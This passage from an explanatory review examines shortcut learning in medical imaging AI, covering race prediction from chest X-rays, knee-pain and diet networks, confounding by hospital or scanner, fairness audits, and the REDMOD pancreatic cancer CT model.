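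To test whether the information was in one place, the team divided the X-rays into a three-by-three grid. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the study's preprint, gives the detailed results for distinguishing White patients from others. Removing any one square left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91. When the model had only one square, the AUC was 0.87–0.88 for the top row, 0.81–0.82 for the middle row and 0.60–0.75 for the bottom row. The published article describes most single squares as almost as good as the whole image, which is generous for the middle and bottom rows. The results rule out a marker in one corner as the only source, but not something that affects the whole image, such as the X-ray machine's settings.

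### How much comes from taking the image

Gichoya and colleagues doubted that differences in how the images were taken explained their results. Networks trained on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital site performed about as well as the others. In Boston and Stanford, all patients had their X-rays in the same places and by the same procedures, "presumably independently of race".

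Later work questioned this presumption. According to *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026), a 2024 study by W. Lotter identified technical factors such as the view as major contributors to race prediction. In the posteroanterior view, the X-rays pass from back to front, usually while the patient stands. In the anteroposterior view, they pass from front to back, often because the patient is too ill to leave bed. If one racial group has a larger share of its X-rays taken in bed, a network that can identify the view can use it to help predict race.

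Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested how well models can predict race from chest X-rays with all anatomy removed. They reduced each of 298,827 X-rays to a count of the pixels in each shade of grey, which keeps the overall brightness and contrast but removes every shape. Their best model predicted race from these counts with an AUC of 0.77, but part of that performance probably comes from recognising the hospital. The same type of model reached 0.60 on the Boston X-rays alone and 0.66 on all the others together, but 0.77 on the combined set. Black patients make up a smaller share of the Boston collection than of most of the others, so shades of grey that reveal the hospital also give a clue to race.

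Burns and colleagues also provide the best evidence that settings are not the whole explanation. They trained networks on complete X-rays from one scanner model, with the tube voltage fixed and the exposure within a narrow range, and the AUC was still 0.99. Unrecorded differences, such as how staff position patients, could remain, but the main recorded settings cannot account for a result that high.

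*RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI system that compares two sets of X-rays and describes how they differ. When it compared racial groups, it attributed the differences to how the images were taken, not to anatomy. This is weak evidence about the source of the signal, because the system's first answer was right only 47% of the time in tests on sets with a known difference, and a system that must put differences into words is likely to miss patterns that nobody has a name for.

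The view and other aspects of imaging contribute to the signal, but no one has identified a set of differences that accounts for the networks' performance.

### Would a radiologist notice?

Banerjee and colleagues warned that if a model secretly used race to "misclassify all Black patients", radiologists could not tell from the images. The published article refers more cautiously to race-specific errors. The argument requires that models can recognise race, that they use it when detecting disease, and that radiologists cannot see the resulting pattern of errors.

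The race-prediction experiments support the first premise. The third depends partly on whether radiologists can see race. Gichoya and colleagues relied on a widely held belief about this and did not test it. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared an AI model with three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience of chest imaging, who judged the race, sex and age of patients from 480 X-rays. These attributes were easier to extract from the model's internal values than from the radiologists' judgements. The radiologists had no training for the task, so the comparison does not show whether they could learn it, as people partly learned to tell male retinas from female ones.

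A radiologist who cannot see race in an X-ray can still see many diseases, and can correct a model that misses a large collapsed lung. But the radiologist cannot see that the model's errors fall on one group. About 17% of the patients in the Boston collection are Black. If collapsed lungs were equally common in all groups, a model that missed every case in Black patients and none in anyone else would have an overall sensitivity of 83%, which could look like the result of an ordinary imperfect test.

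The risk is greater when radiologists do not read every image, for example if a hospital uses software to decide which scans need no further attention. It is also greater when the model predicts something radiologists cannot see.

### Encoding and use

The second premise is the most disputed. Banerjee and colleagues tested it by training a network to detect disease in chest X-rays, without giving it any information about race. They then replaced its last layer and trained only the new one to predict race from the network's internal values. The new layer reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients, 0.84 for White patients and 0.80 for Asian patients. The published article's list of experiments omits this one.

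The experiment shows that the network encoded race. The preprint also concluded that disease models are likely to use such cues in their decisions. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) replied in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that this conclusion does not follow.

A network can encode race without using it to score disease. Suppose a network has only two internal values, a and b, which vary independently and by the same amount from patient to patient. Its last layer adds them, so the disease score is a + b. Suppose also that a − b is higher in one racial group. A new last layer that subtracts b from a could then predict race. But a + b does not rise or fall with a − b, so the difference between the groups does not affect the disease score.

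Glocker and colleagues then repeated the experiment on CheXpert with four networks, two of which had never encountered a medical image in training.

| What the fixed part of the network had learned | AUC, White | AUC, Asian | AUC, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| To detect disease in X-rays of all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| To detect disease in X-rays of White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
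| To classify ordinary photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (its numbers were random) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on ordinary photographs could not have learned to use race when detecting disease, yet its internal values predicted race just as well as the disease model's did. General-purpose measurements of edges and textures seem to be enough for the new last layer to learn to predict race. Being able to predict race from the disease model's internal values therefore does not show whether that model uses race to detect disease, though being unable to would have been good evidence that it does not.

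Glocker and colleagues also trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together. Race was much easier to predict from this network's internal values than from those of an ordinary disease model, with an AUC about 0.17 higher on average, but the network detected disease no better. This suggests that information about race helped little in detecting disease. They found no strong evidence that ordinary disease models use race, but acknowledged that their methods could miss weak effects.

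The most direct way to test whether a model uses the race-related pattern in an X-ray would be to change only that pattern and see whether the disease score changes, as researchers have done with the vessels in retinal photographs. But nobody has isolated the pattern. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* instead proposes varying how strongly a model encodes an attribute and checking whether the differences in performance between groups change with it.

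### Removing the signal

An overseer who suspects a model of using race might try to remove that information from the images. The cropping and filtering experiments show that this is difficult, because the signal is not confined to one region and an image degraded enough to hide race is likely to be useless for diagnosis too.

Sutariya and Petersen tried milder changes. They trained disease models on Boston X-rays after blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them, or cropping the image to a rectangle around the lungs. They tested how well a new last layer could predict race, both on other Boston X-rays and on X-rays from Stanford.

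| Image given to the model | Race AUC, Boston | Race AUC, Stanford | Disease AUC, Boston | Disease AUC, Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole X-ray | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Cropped to the lungs | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| Everything else blacked out | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |

They recommend cropping because it lowered the race AUC at Stanford with almost no loss in detecting disease. But the benefit is modest. Cropping did not affect race prediction in Boston, and the average gap in disease AUC between racial groups fell only from 0.078 to 0.068 at Stanford and rose slightly in Boston. The race AUC at Stanford may also have fallen only because a last layer trained on Boston X-rays transferred less well.

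Even with whole X-rays, race was much harder to read from these models than from the one in the preprint. Sutariya and Petersen used only frontal views and one X-ray per patient, and they balanced the diseases across racial groups in the Boston test set. Some of the preprint's score of 0.86 may therefore have come from differences in views and diseases. An overseer may be able to remove more of the signal by choosing the data carefully than by cutting up the images.

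Another approach is to remove the information from the model's internal values during training. A second network tries to predict the patient's group from those values, and training adjusts the first network so that the second one fails. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared this method with several others, using 3,456 models trained on the Boston X-rays. It measured the gap between groups in how often a model missed disease.

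Models that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.71 for race in models that detected fluid around the lungs, and 0.82 for age in models that identified X-rays with no finding. These correlations do not prove that the models used the attribute, because something else about their training could increase both the encoding and the gap. The results of removing the attribute are stronger evidence. Ordinary models that looked for an enlarged heart had a gap of about 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. Several methods, including the one with the second network, nearly closed that gap on new Boston X-rays with little loss in AUC. However, among models that identified X-rays with no finding, those with smaller gaps in missed disease tended to have larger differences between groups in how well their scores matched actual risk.

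The improvement often did not carry over to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of a task and an attribute. In five of them, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was positive but weak. An overseer who picked the model with the smallest gap in Boston could therefore get a larger gap at another hospital than with a different model. On average, picking the model that encoded the attribute least worked better, and the method with the second network gave the smallest gaps elsewhere.

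This advice rests on 42 combinations of hospital dataset, task and attribute. Only eight involve race, because CheXpert was the only one of the five outside datasets that recorded it. The rest concern age and sex.

One network found unrecognised sources of pain in Black patients' knee X-rays, which suggests that removing everything related to race could also discard useful information.

### Correcting the threshold

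Some of the gaps may not require any change to the model. Suppose it scores two sick patients in one group at 0.8 and 0.6, and two healthy ones at 0.5 and 0.3. In another group, every score is 0.2 lower, so the sick patients get 0.6 and 0.4 and the healthy ones 0.3 and 0.1. The model separates sick from healthy perfectly within each group, with an AUC of 1.0. But a threshold of 0.55 for everyone catches both sick patients in the first group and only one in the second.

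Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray models at hospitals in Boston and Stanford. Within each hospital, no model had a significant difference in AUC between racial groups. When the groups shared a threshold, however, their false alarm rates differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median differences were 12 and 6 extra false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. Models built on a network with random weights had much the same gap, so it does not depend on what the main part of the network has learned, and retraining that part may be the wrong remedy.

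A hospital could set a separate threshold for each racial group, but it would then have to use each patient's race to decide who gets a diagnosis. A less intrusive option is to set a separate threshold for each X-ray view. Lotfinia and colleagues report that Lotter did this and reduced the difference in missed disease between racial groups. The software needs only information about how staff took the image, but someone still needs the patients' race to confirm that the correction works.

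### Auditing errors by group

Gichoya and colleagues concluded that developers should audit performance by race, sex and age instead of relying on attempts to make models blind to race. Such an audit is an outcome check done separately for each group, and it can detect unequal errors whether or not the model uses race. But it requires a record of each patient's race, which radiologists usually do not have when they read a scan. The hospital or the regulator should therefore do the audit, since they can link the model's output to patient records.

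Those records are often incomplete. Race is unknown for 28% of the CheXpert patients and 15% of the Boston patients in the study by Gichoya and colleagues. Small groups also give imprecise results. When Glocker and colleagues tested a model on CheXpert, its sensitivity for fluid around the lungs was 71% in Black patients and 77% in White patients. Even with almost 900 X-rays of Black patients with the condition, the 95% confidence interval for the 71% figure ran from 68% to 74%. A smaller hospital could easily miss a six-point gap.

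An auditor who finds a gap between groups also has to work out what caused it. In both collections, Black patients were younger on average than White patients, and disease rates differed between the two groups. Glocker and colleagues therefore resampled the test sets to balance race, age and disease. Before resampling, the CheXpert model wrongly labelled as "no finding" 23% of the X-rays of Black patients that had a finding and 20% of those of White patients. After resampling, the figure was 20% for both groups. The gap in sensitivity for fluid around the lungs remained, at 72% for Black patients and 78% for White patients, so differences in age and disease could not explain it.

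Resampling cannot correct errors in the diagnoses themselves. If doctors systematically miss a disease in one group, the labels will contain the same mistakes, and an audit will count the model as correct whenever it repeats them. Finding such errors requires evidence that doesn't depend on the original reading, such as CT scans of the same patients.

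## Pain and diet predicted from the same knee X-rays

A model trained on radiologists' readings also learns their mistakes. Researchers can avoid this by training on a label that does not come from radiologists, such as the patient's reported pain. But the model may then predict that label from information unrelated to the disease, and a radiologist cannot rule this out by looking at the X-ray, because the model is meant to find what radiologists miss.

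Two studies trained the same standard network design, ResNet-18, on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or a high risk of it. One team trained the network to predict pain and concluded that the usual way of grading knee X-rays overlooks real sources of pain, especially in Black patients. The other trained it to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, and concluded that researchers should distrust results of this kind until they have much stronger evidence.

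### Learning from patients' reports of pain

Radiologists grade osteoarthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in White British populations. Black patients report more pain than White patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from causes outside the knee, such as stress, or from knee damage that the grade misses. Doctors would lean towards psychosocial help in the first case and towards physiotherapy, drugs or surgery in the second.

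In 2021, Emma Pierson and four colleagues tried to decide between these explanations in a *Nature Medicine* paper. They trained their network on X-rays from 2,877 people to predict a pain score for each knee, and tested it on 1,295 others. The score came from a questionnaire and ran from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning more pain. They also trained the network to predict 19 features that radiologists had graded, hoping this would steer it towards medically relevant patterns.

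The network's score explained 16% of the variation in reported pain, compared with 10% for the standard grade. Neither is much, but the team mainly wanted to explain the difference between groups. They fitted this equation twice, once with each measure of severity:

pain = a + b · severity + c · group

Here "group" is 1 for Black patients and 0 for everyone else, so c is the gap in pain between Black patients and others whose knees have the same measured severity. Without adjusting for severity, the gap was 10.6 points. Adjusting for the standard grade reduced it to 9.7, and adjusting for the network's score reduced it to 6.1. The grade therefore accounted for 9% of the gap (95% confidence interval 3% to 16%) and the network's score for 43% (33% to 56%). The team found smaller improvements for the gaps by income and education.

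| Groups compared | Gap in pain score | Share explained by the standard grade | Share explained by the network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients and others | 10.6 | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 8% | 30% |

The choice of measure could affect who gets a knee replacement. The team simulated a rule under which patients are considered for surgery if a knee has both severe pain and severe osteoarthritis. The share of Black patients' knees that qualified was 11% when osteoarthritis was measured with the standard grade and 22% when it was measured with the network's score. The team called this analysis speculative because they did not observe surgeons' decisions and could not tell whether the additional patients would benefit from surgery.

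### Beans and beer

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) deliberately chose labels that a knee X-ray should not reveal. Their networks predicted which patients avoided refried beans with an AUC of 0.63 and which avoided beer with an AUC of 0.73.

The team traced these results to several confounding variables, which are factors related to both the image and the patient's diet. These included differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site, according to *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, an article from Dartmouth Health, the researchers' hospital system. A network could also learn to predict the year of an X-ray. When the team blocked one of these clues, the network learned to use another that it had not used before, and no preprocessing of the images solved the problem.

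Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) showed in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* that a ResNet-18 could predict the clinical centre from X-rays in the same collection. Patients' characteristics and outcomes differ between centres, so a model can use the centre to help predict them.

Some of the clues may come from the body. For example, if more women than men avoid beer, a network that can recognise sex can predict better than chance who avoids it. Networks that predict smoking from retinal photographs may have used sex in the same way. That would still be a shortcut, although it relies on real anatomy. Hill said that the problem "goes beyond bias from clues of race or gender".

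The scores alone don't distinguish the pain result from the diet results. Explaining 16% of the variation in pain means a correlation of 0.4. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, that corresponds to an AUC of slightly under 0.7 for picking out the knees with severe pain, which makes the network roughly as good at predicting pain as beer avoidance. Most readers would still find the pain result far more believable. Hill describes this tendency in Ocean State Media's *Dartmouth study shows AI could be double-edged sword in medical research*, saying that when a model finds an association, "we presume it must be from something in the physiology".

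### A model that recognises only the clinic

A network can predict diet from knee X-rays that show no sign of diet, by recognising which clinic took them. Suppose two clinics each X-ray 100 patients, and 60 patients at the first avoid beer but only 30 at the second do. A model that labels everyone at the first clinic an avoider and everyone at the second a drinker is right about 60 patients at the first and 70 at the second, or 65% overall. Labelling everyone a drinker would be right 55% of the time.

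The model's AUC is also about 0.65, slightly above the real result for refried beans. But it gives every patient at the same clinic the same score, so its AUC within either clinic is 0.5, and it has no basis for scoring patients at a third clinic. For the model to reach the 0.73 that Hill and colleagues found for beer, the two clinics would need rates of about 70% and 25%. A difference that large seems unlikely, so the beer network probably combined several clues.

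Something very similar happened with pneumonia. The detector that could identify a hospital from a metal token comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues' *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). They used chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of the images were labeled as pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. Sorting the combined test images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on images from both hospitals gave the following results.

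| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Both hospitals together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana, which supplied no training images | 0.815 |

The first figure looks excellent, but much of it reflects the difference between the hospitals. The network was about as good in Indiana as at Mount Sinai, so it had learned something about pneumonia. An overseer who saw only the 0.931 would have overestimated how much. (The Indiana figure is imprecise, because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia.)

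Zech and colleagues then varied the difference in pneumonia rates between the two hospitals' training images, keeping everything else as similar as they could. With pneumonia in 5% of the training images from each hospital, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. Rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH gave the network a stronger shortcut, which raised the AUC to 0.899 in the ordinary test on new images from the two hospitals but lowered it to 0.641 in Indiana.

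Removing the token would not have helped much. The team divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them each identified the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The identifying signal may come from how each hospital processes or compresses its images, which nobody would notice on a screen.

### Negative controls

The diet networks are a negative control for the whole collection. They show that success on new patients from the Osteoarthritis Initiative is weak evidence that a network has found anything in the knee. Pierson's team did not report such a control. They trained the same design to predict the standard grade, and it performed about as well as earlier models built for that purpose, but this shows only that the method can find a known signal.

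The diet results don't prove that the pain network used the same clues. Recognising the clinic helps a network more when the label varies more between clinics, and pain may vary less than beer drinking. A useful control for the pain study would be a label that is unrelated to knees but varies between sites and years about as much as pain does.

Beer avoidance also keeps the link between label and clinic, which random shuffling of the labels destroys. Delavari's team used shuffled labels as the control in their study of retinal photographs. Shuffling can reveal a fault in the procedure, such as test images leaking into the training set. But the model in the example above, which recognises only the clinic, would fail on shuffled labels and so pass the control.

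Researchers can also keep the label and remove the part of the image that should matter. *Mask of Truth* reports tests of networks on images with various regions covered. The tests found strong evidence of shortcuts for chest X-rays. They found none for glaucoma in photographs of the retina, but the paper warns that a network can respond to the correct region and still use the wrong feature in it. The same limit applies to knees, because a clue to the patient's sex or weight may lie in the joint itself and would remain visible with the rest of the image covered.

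### Splitting the data by site

Holding back an entire site is a stricter test than holding back patients. Pierson's team trained the network on four of the study's five recruitment sites, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every site had been the test site. The network could not have learned the typical pain level at a site it had not been trained on.

The model passed this test, though its performance dropped somewhat. Averaged over the five sites, its score explained 13% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the standard grade. It accounted for 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the grade. A model that relied entirely on recognising sites would have failed, as it would in the two-clinic example.

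Shortcuts can also exist within a site. Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai came from the emergency department or an inpatient ward, and it was right for all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common in the ward images (41.1%, against 32.8% of the emergency images). The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they went through the images by hand.

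### Matching on confounders

If researchers suspect that a model is using a particular clue, they can compare only patients who are alike in that respect. In the two-clinic example, comparing each beer avoider with drinkers at the same clinic brings the AUC down to 0.5.

Pierson's team did the equivalent with a regression. Before any adjustment, a one-point difference in the network's score was associated with a 0.94-point difference in reported pain. That figure fell to 0.77 after they adjusted for recruitment site, visit, which knee it was, age, sex, marital status, body mass index, previous knee surgery or injury, smoking and drinking. Most of the relationship therefore remained even after adjusting for drinking, which is close to what Hill's networks predicted. The score also predicted pain better than the standard grade within each of four weight categories.

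The pain study passes this test for everything on the list. The list omits the X-ray machine and its settings, although the site and the visit may partly stand in for them. Researchers can adjust only for what somebody recorded, and nobody may have thought to record clues that people cannot see.

### Later pain and MRI scans

The network's score also predicted how patients fared at follow-up visits. Among patients with the same pain at the start, those whose score was worse by one standard deviation (a typical difference between patients) had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain later. Their knees also worsened slightly more on the standard grade. A clue to the scanner or the year would predict these outcomes only if it also identified patients whose knees were about to get worse, so this is some of the best evidence that the signal is real.

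About a fifth of the observations came with an MRI scan, which shows cartilage and bone marrow that an X-ray does not, and radiologists had graded these scans. The MRI grades explained 14% of the variation in pain, compared with 20% for the network's score in the same patients. They accounted for only 2% of the racial gap in pain, compared with 52% for the network's score. The MRI grades may overlook the same damage as the X-ray grades. But if the unexplained pain comes from the knee, one would expect grades from a more detailed scan to account for more of the gap, so part of the network's success may come from something other than signs of knee damage.

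### External validation

Pierson's team did not test their network on patients from outside the Osteoarthritis Initiative, though they recommended that this be done. The five sites all belonged to one study and recruited the same kind of volunteer, so testing the network on a site held out of training is easier than testing it on patients at an ordinary hospital.

External validation can miss shortcuts too, as early COVID-19 detectors showed. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt the kind of model that several groups had reported as highly accurate. These groups had taken their COVID-19 X-rays from one source and the rest from another. This is the two-clinic example with rates of 100% and 0%, so a model could score perfectly by recognising the source.

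The rebuilt model did well on new images from the same sources but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. The researchers then swapped the small markers that show left and right between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The swap multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the X-ray without COVID-19 and divided them by about 280 for the other. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

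Some of the half that remained did not come from signs of the disease either. Patients were positioned differently in the COVID-19 images than in the others, and the difference was similar in both collections, so a model that used positioning would partly succeed in Spain as well. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the model's performance came from signs of the disease.

Medical practice creates shortcuts that appear at almost every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by putting a tube in the chest, and Zech and colleagues warn that a network trained to detect collapsed lungs may learn to detect the tube instead. Such a network would do well at any hospital that treats the condition the same way, but it would miss patients arriving in an emergency department, who have no tube yet and need the diagnosis most.

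Another option is to check the data before training a model on them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to a single property of an image, such as sharpness or contrast. If one of these networks can separate the COVID-19 images from the others, its property is a shortcut. The COVID-19 images differed from the others in both sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. The check covers only the properties tested, so it would have missed a difference in positioning.

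### Whether the pain network detected race

The 43% figure could be too high if the network can recognise race, a possibility these checks do not fully address. Networks can predict race from X-rays of the chest, neck and hand, so one trained on knees may be able to as well. Black patients in the study reported more pain, so a network that could recognise race would predict more pain for them whatever the state of their knees. The regression would then attribute part of the gap to "severity", although that part of the score reflected only the patient's race.

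When Pierson's team adjusted for race, income and education, the figure of 0.94 fell only to 0.83. The score also predicted pain better than the standard grade within every group they examined. So the network did much more than recognise race. But a score can combine real information about the knee with a guess at the patient's race, and these tests don't show how much of the 43% comes from each.

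The team also trained the network without any Black patients, and its score still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the standard grade did, or about a fifth of the gap. This network could not have learned that Black patients report more pain, so guessing race is a poor explanation for its result. Networks trained on equally large but diverse sets accounted for 4.9 times as much as the grade on average. The team thought these networks did better because a network needs Black patients' X-rays to learn which kinds of damage hurt them. The diverse networks may also, or instead, have partly learned to recognise race.

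The evidence therefore supports the claim that knee X-rays contain information about pain that the standard grade leaves out, and that this information explains some of the racial gap. A fifth of the gap is a safer estimate than 43%. An overseer could reasonably allow the score in research, or as a reason to re-examine a painful knee with a low grade. Using it to decide who gets surgery would require a test at other hospitals, and evidence that patients with a bad score and a low grade benefit from the operation. Pierson's team suggested showing doctors a heat map beside the score, but that would offer little protection, since the bean network also produced saliency maps, which *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* calls spurious.

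### Shortcuts in current medical models

Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network trained once on a broad collection of images and then adapted to many tasks. According to *SHORTKIT-ML*, a shortcut in such a network can spread to every task built on it. The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes a test of 20 foundation models for tissue slides on images from 34 medical centres. Several models represented slides from the same centre as more alike than slides showing the same biology.

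A model may encode which hospital an image came from without using that information. The same review describes an experiment in which a researcher removed hospital information from the internal values of one of these models, UNI. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961, so the model needed little of the hospital information, at least for that disease task.

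The evidence that models use shortcuts is more direct for chest X-rays. *RoentMod* (2025) presents a tool that edits an X-ray to add or change a chosen disease. Many publicly available models, including foundation models, turned out to use signs of one disease as a shortcut to predicting another. Radiologists can see these signs, so they have some chance of catching the resulting errors. The researchers could remove the shortcut by adding edited images to the training data because they knew what to edit. To do the same for whatever reveals the year a knee X-ray was taken, they would first have to identify it.

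General-purpose AI models that accept both text and images can also take a shortcut by answering from the text. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) tested GPT-5 on multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that pair an image with a short case description. It scored 80.89% with the images and 67.56% without them. Part of the text-only score is legitimate, because a doctor can often guess a diagnosis from the patient's history. But the higher score is weak evidence of how well the model reads images.

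*NeuroQA* (2026), a set of questions about brain MRI scans, cites a finding that leading models keep 70–99% of their accuracy on medical image questions when the images are missing. Its designers balanced the answers and reworded the questions to remove clues in the text, but answering from the text alone still scored 49.4%, compared with 39.5% for chance. Clinicians averaged 48.9% on a sample of 100 questions, so matching their score would not show that a model had used the scan.

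The habit can also lead to wrong diagnoses. In *ClinEdge* (2026), an orthopaedic surgeon graded seven leading AI systems' answers to 32 real cases, and 19 other physicians reviewed the grades. When a patient's history was misleading but the image was correct, the systems followed the history. They also tended to stop at the first abnormality in an image, and their wrong answers were fluent and expressed no doubt. The researchers chose cases that defeat pattern-matching, so the results show how these systems fail but not how often. A hospital can test its own software for this weakness by rerunning past cases without the image, or with another patient's image, and counting how many answers stay the same.

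## Pancreatic cancer flagged on CT scans that look normal

A cancer diagnosis is a firmer label for a scan than a patient's report of pain is for a knee X-ray, because knee pain can have causes outside the knee. Researchers can take scans from before the diagnosis, in which radiologists saw nothing wrong, and train a model to distinguish them from scans of people who stayed free of the disease.

A team at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, built a model that flags pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma, the most common pancreatic cancer, on CT scans that look normal. Doctors usually find this cancer too late. *Accelerated Pancreatic Volume Loss as a Potential Pre-Diagnostic Imaging Biomarker* (Nakahodo, Ujita and colleagues, 2026) gives a five-year survival rate of 43.6% for localised tumours and 3.4% for those that have spread to distant organs. *Next-generation AI for visually occult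 pancreatic cancer detection in a low-prevalence setting* (Mukherjee, Antony and colleagues, April 2026) presents the Mayo model, REDMOD (Radiomics-based Early Detection MODel), which gives an abdominal CT scan a risk score. When REDMOD flags a patient whose scan looks normal, the doctor has no lump to biopsy.

### Missed cancers and occult cancers

The team distinguishes missed cancers, which an expert can find by looking at the old scan again, from visually occult ones. A visually occult cancer shows no discernible mass even on expert re-review, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT*. A radiologist could therefore check the model's flag by looking again if the cancer was missed, but not if it was occult.

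A scan without a mass isn't necessarily normal, because it can still show other signs. *Radiologists' Expectations of Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer Imaging* mentions irregular tissue and a loss of the normal fatty marbling, which reviewers have found on scans up to 34 months before diagnosis. *Uncertainty-aware Coarse-to-Fine Main Pancreatic Duct Segmentation for Width Measurement in 3D MRCP* (2026) cites a study by Toshima and colleagues in which most patients had a focal abnormality on CT at least a year before diagnosis. Nakahodo's team reports that 27–38% of patients had visible local shrinkage on such early scans.

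REDMOD's own test also suggests that some of the signal is visible. Two radiologists who read the test scans without knowing the outcomes flagged 39% of the future cancer patients and only about 8% of the others. Ajit Goenka, the study's senior author, told GI & Hepatology News that the relevant information lies "below the threshold of human visual perception", but that can be true of only some of these scans.

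### How REDMOD scores a scan

A neural network first outlines the pancreas on the scan. A radiologist can check only this step by eye, because an outline that includes part of the bowel is visibly wrong. The software then calculates 968 measurements of the tissue inside the outline, according to The ASCO Post's *AI Model Enables Earlier Detection of Pancreatic Cancer on Routine CT Scans*. Many of them come from versions of the scan processed with wavelet filters, which separate fine from coarse variation in brightness.

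Two rows of four pixels with brightness values 50, 54, 50, 54 and 50, 50, 54, 54 have the same average and the same spread, so neither statistic distinguishes them. The simplest wavelet filter replaces each pair of neighbours with their average and half their difference. In the first row, the pixels in each pair average 52 and differ by 4, so all the variation is within the pairs. In the second row, the pixels in each pair are equal, and the averages are 50 and 54. Applying the filter again to those averages picks up the variation, at a scale twice as coarse.

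A selection procedure kept 40 of the 968 measurements, favouring those related to later cancer that did not duplicate one another. Two standard methods then combine the 40 into a score. Logistic regression adds them up with weights, and gradient boosting builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. Nine in ten of the chosen measurements came from wavelet-filtered images. Using only unfiltered images lowered the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74.

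The researchers therefore know what kind of feature the model uses. *Can a Radiomic AI Model Facilitate Earlier CT Detection* (Hall, 2026) quotes their description of it as "subtle multiscale textural disruptions and alterations in local intensity gradients". An engineer could write down the formula for each of the 40 measurements and print out a patient's values, which nobody can do for the pattern that reveals race in a chest X-ray. But a radiologist who is told that one of these values is high cannot see this by looking at the pancreas. The formula also doesn't show what has changed in the tissue. The pathologists who learned to recognise tumour cells next to fat had a pattern to look for, but REDMOD's measurements do not give radiologists one.

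They do not provide a location either. The training scans had no visible lesion to mark, so, as Hall reports, the team designed the model to assess the whole gland.

### What the test found

The team used 219 scans from patients who later developed the cancer and 1,243 from people who were still free of it at least three years later. They trained REDMOD on 969 of these scans and tested it on the other 493, including 63 from future cancer patients. Live Science's *New AI model spots pancreatic cancer up to 3 years earlier* gives the radiologists' specificity, which most accounts of the study omit.

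| | REDMOD | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all future cancers | 73.0% | 38.9% |
| Sensitivity, more than two years before diagnosis | 68% | 23% |
| Specificity | 81.1% | 92.2% |

REDMOD caught nearly twice as many cancers as the radiologists, but it also raised more than twice as many false alarms (19% of healthy people, against 8%). A fairer comparison would raise the model's threshold until its specificity matched the radiologists'. A standard calculation that assumes bell-shaped scores puts its sensitivity at that threshold at about 50%, compared with the radiologists' 39%. The radiologists were only three years out of residency, according to Hall, although Mayo Clinic's *AI identifies pancreatic cancer years before diagnosis, offering potential for earlier treatment* (2026) calls them experts. More experienced specialists might have done better.

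The figures for the earliest scans are the most striking and the least certain. Only a quarter of the study's 219 early scans dated from more than two years before diagnosis, so the test set probably included fewer than 30 such scans. The team warned about the small numbers.

The lead time of 475 days is the median gap between a scan and the diagnosis that followed. The team had collected scans taken between three months and three years before diagnosis, so the figure depends on when the patients happened to have a scan and doesn't measure when the signal first appears.

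The ASCO Post gives the 95% confidence interval for the AUC as 0.81 to 0.83. That looks too narrow for a test with 63 cancers. A standard formula gives roughly 0.75 to 0.89. The published interval may describe something other than the uncertainty from having so few patients.

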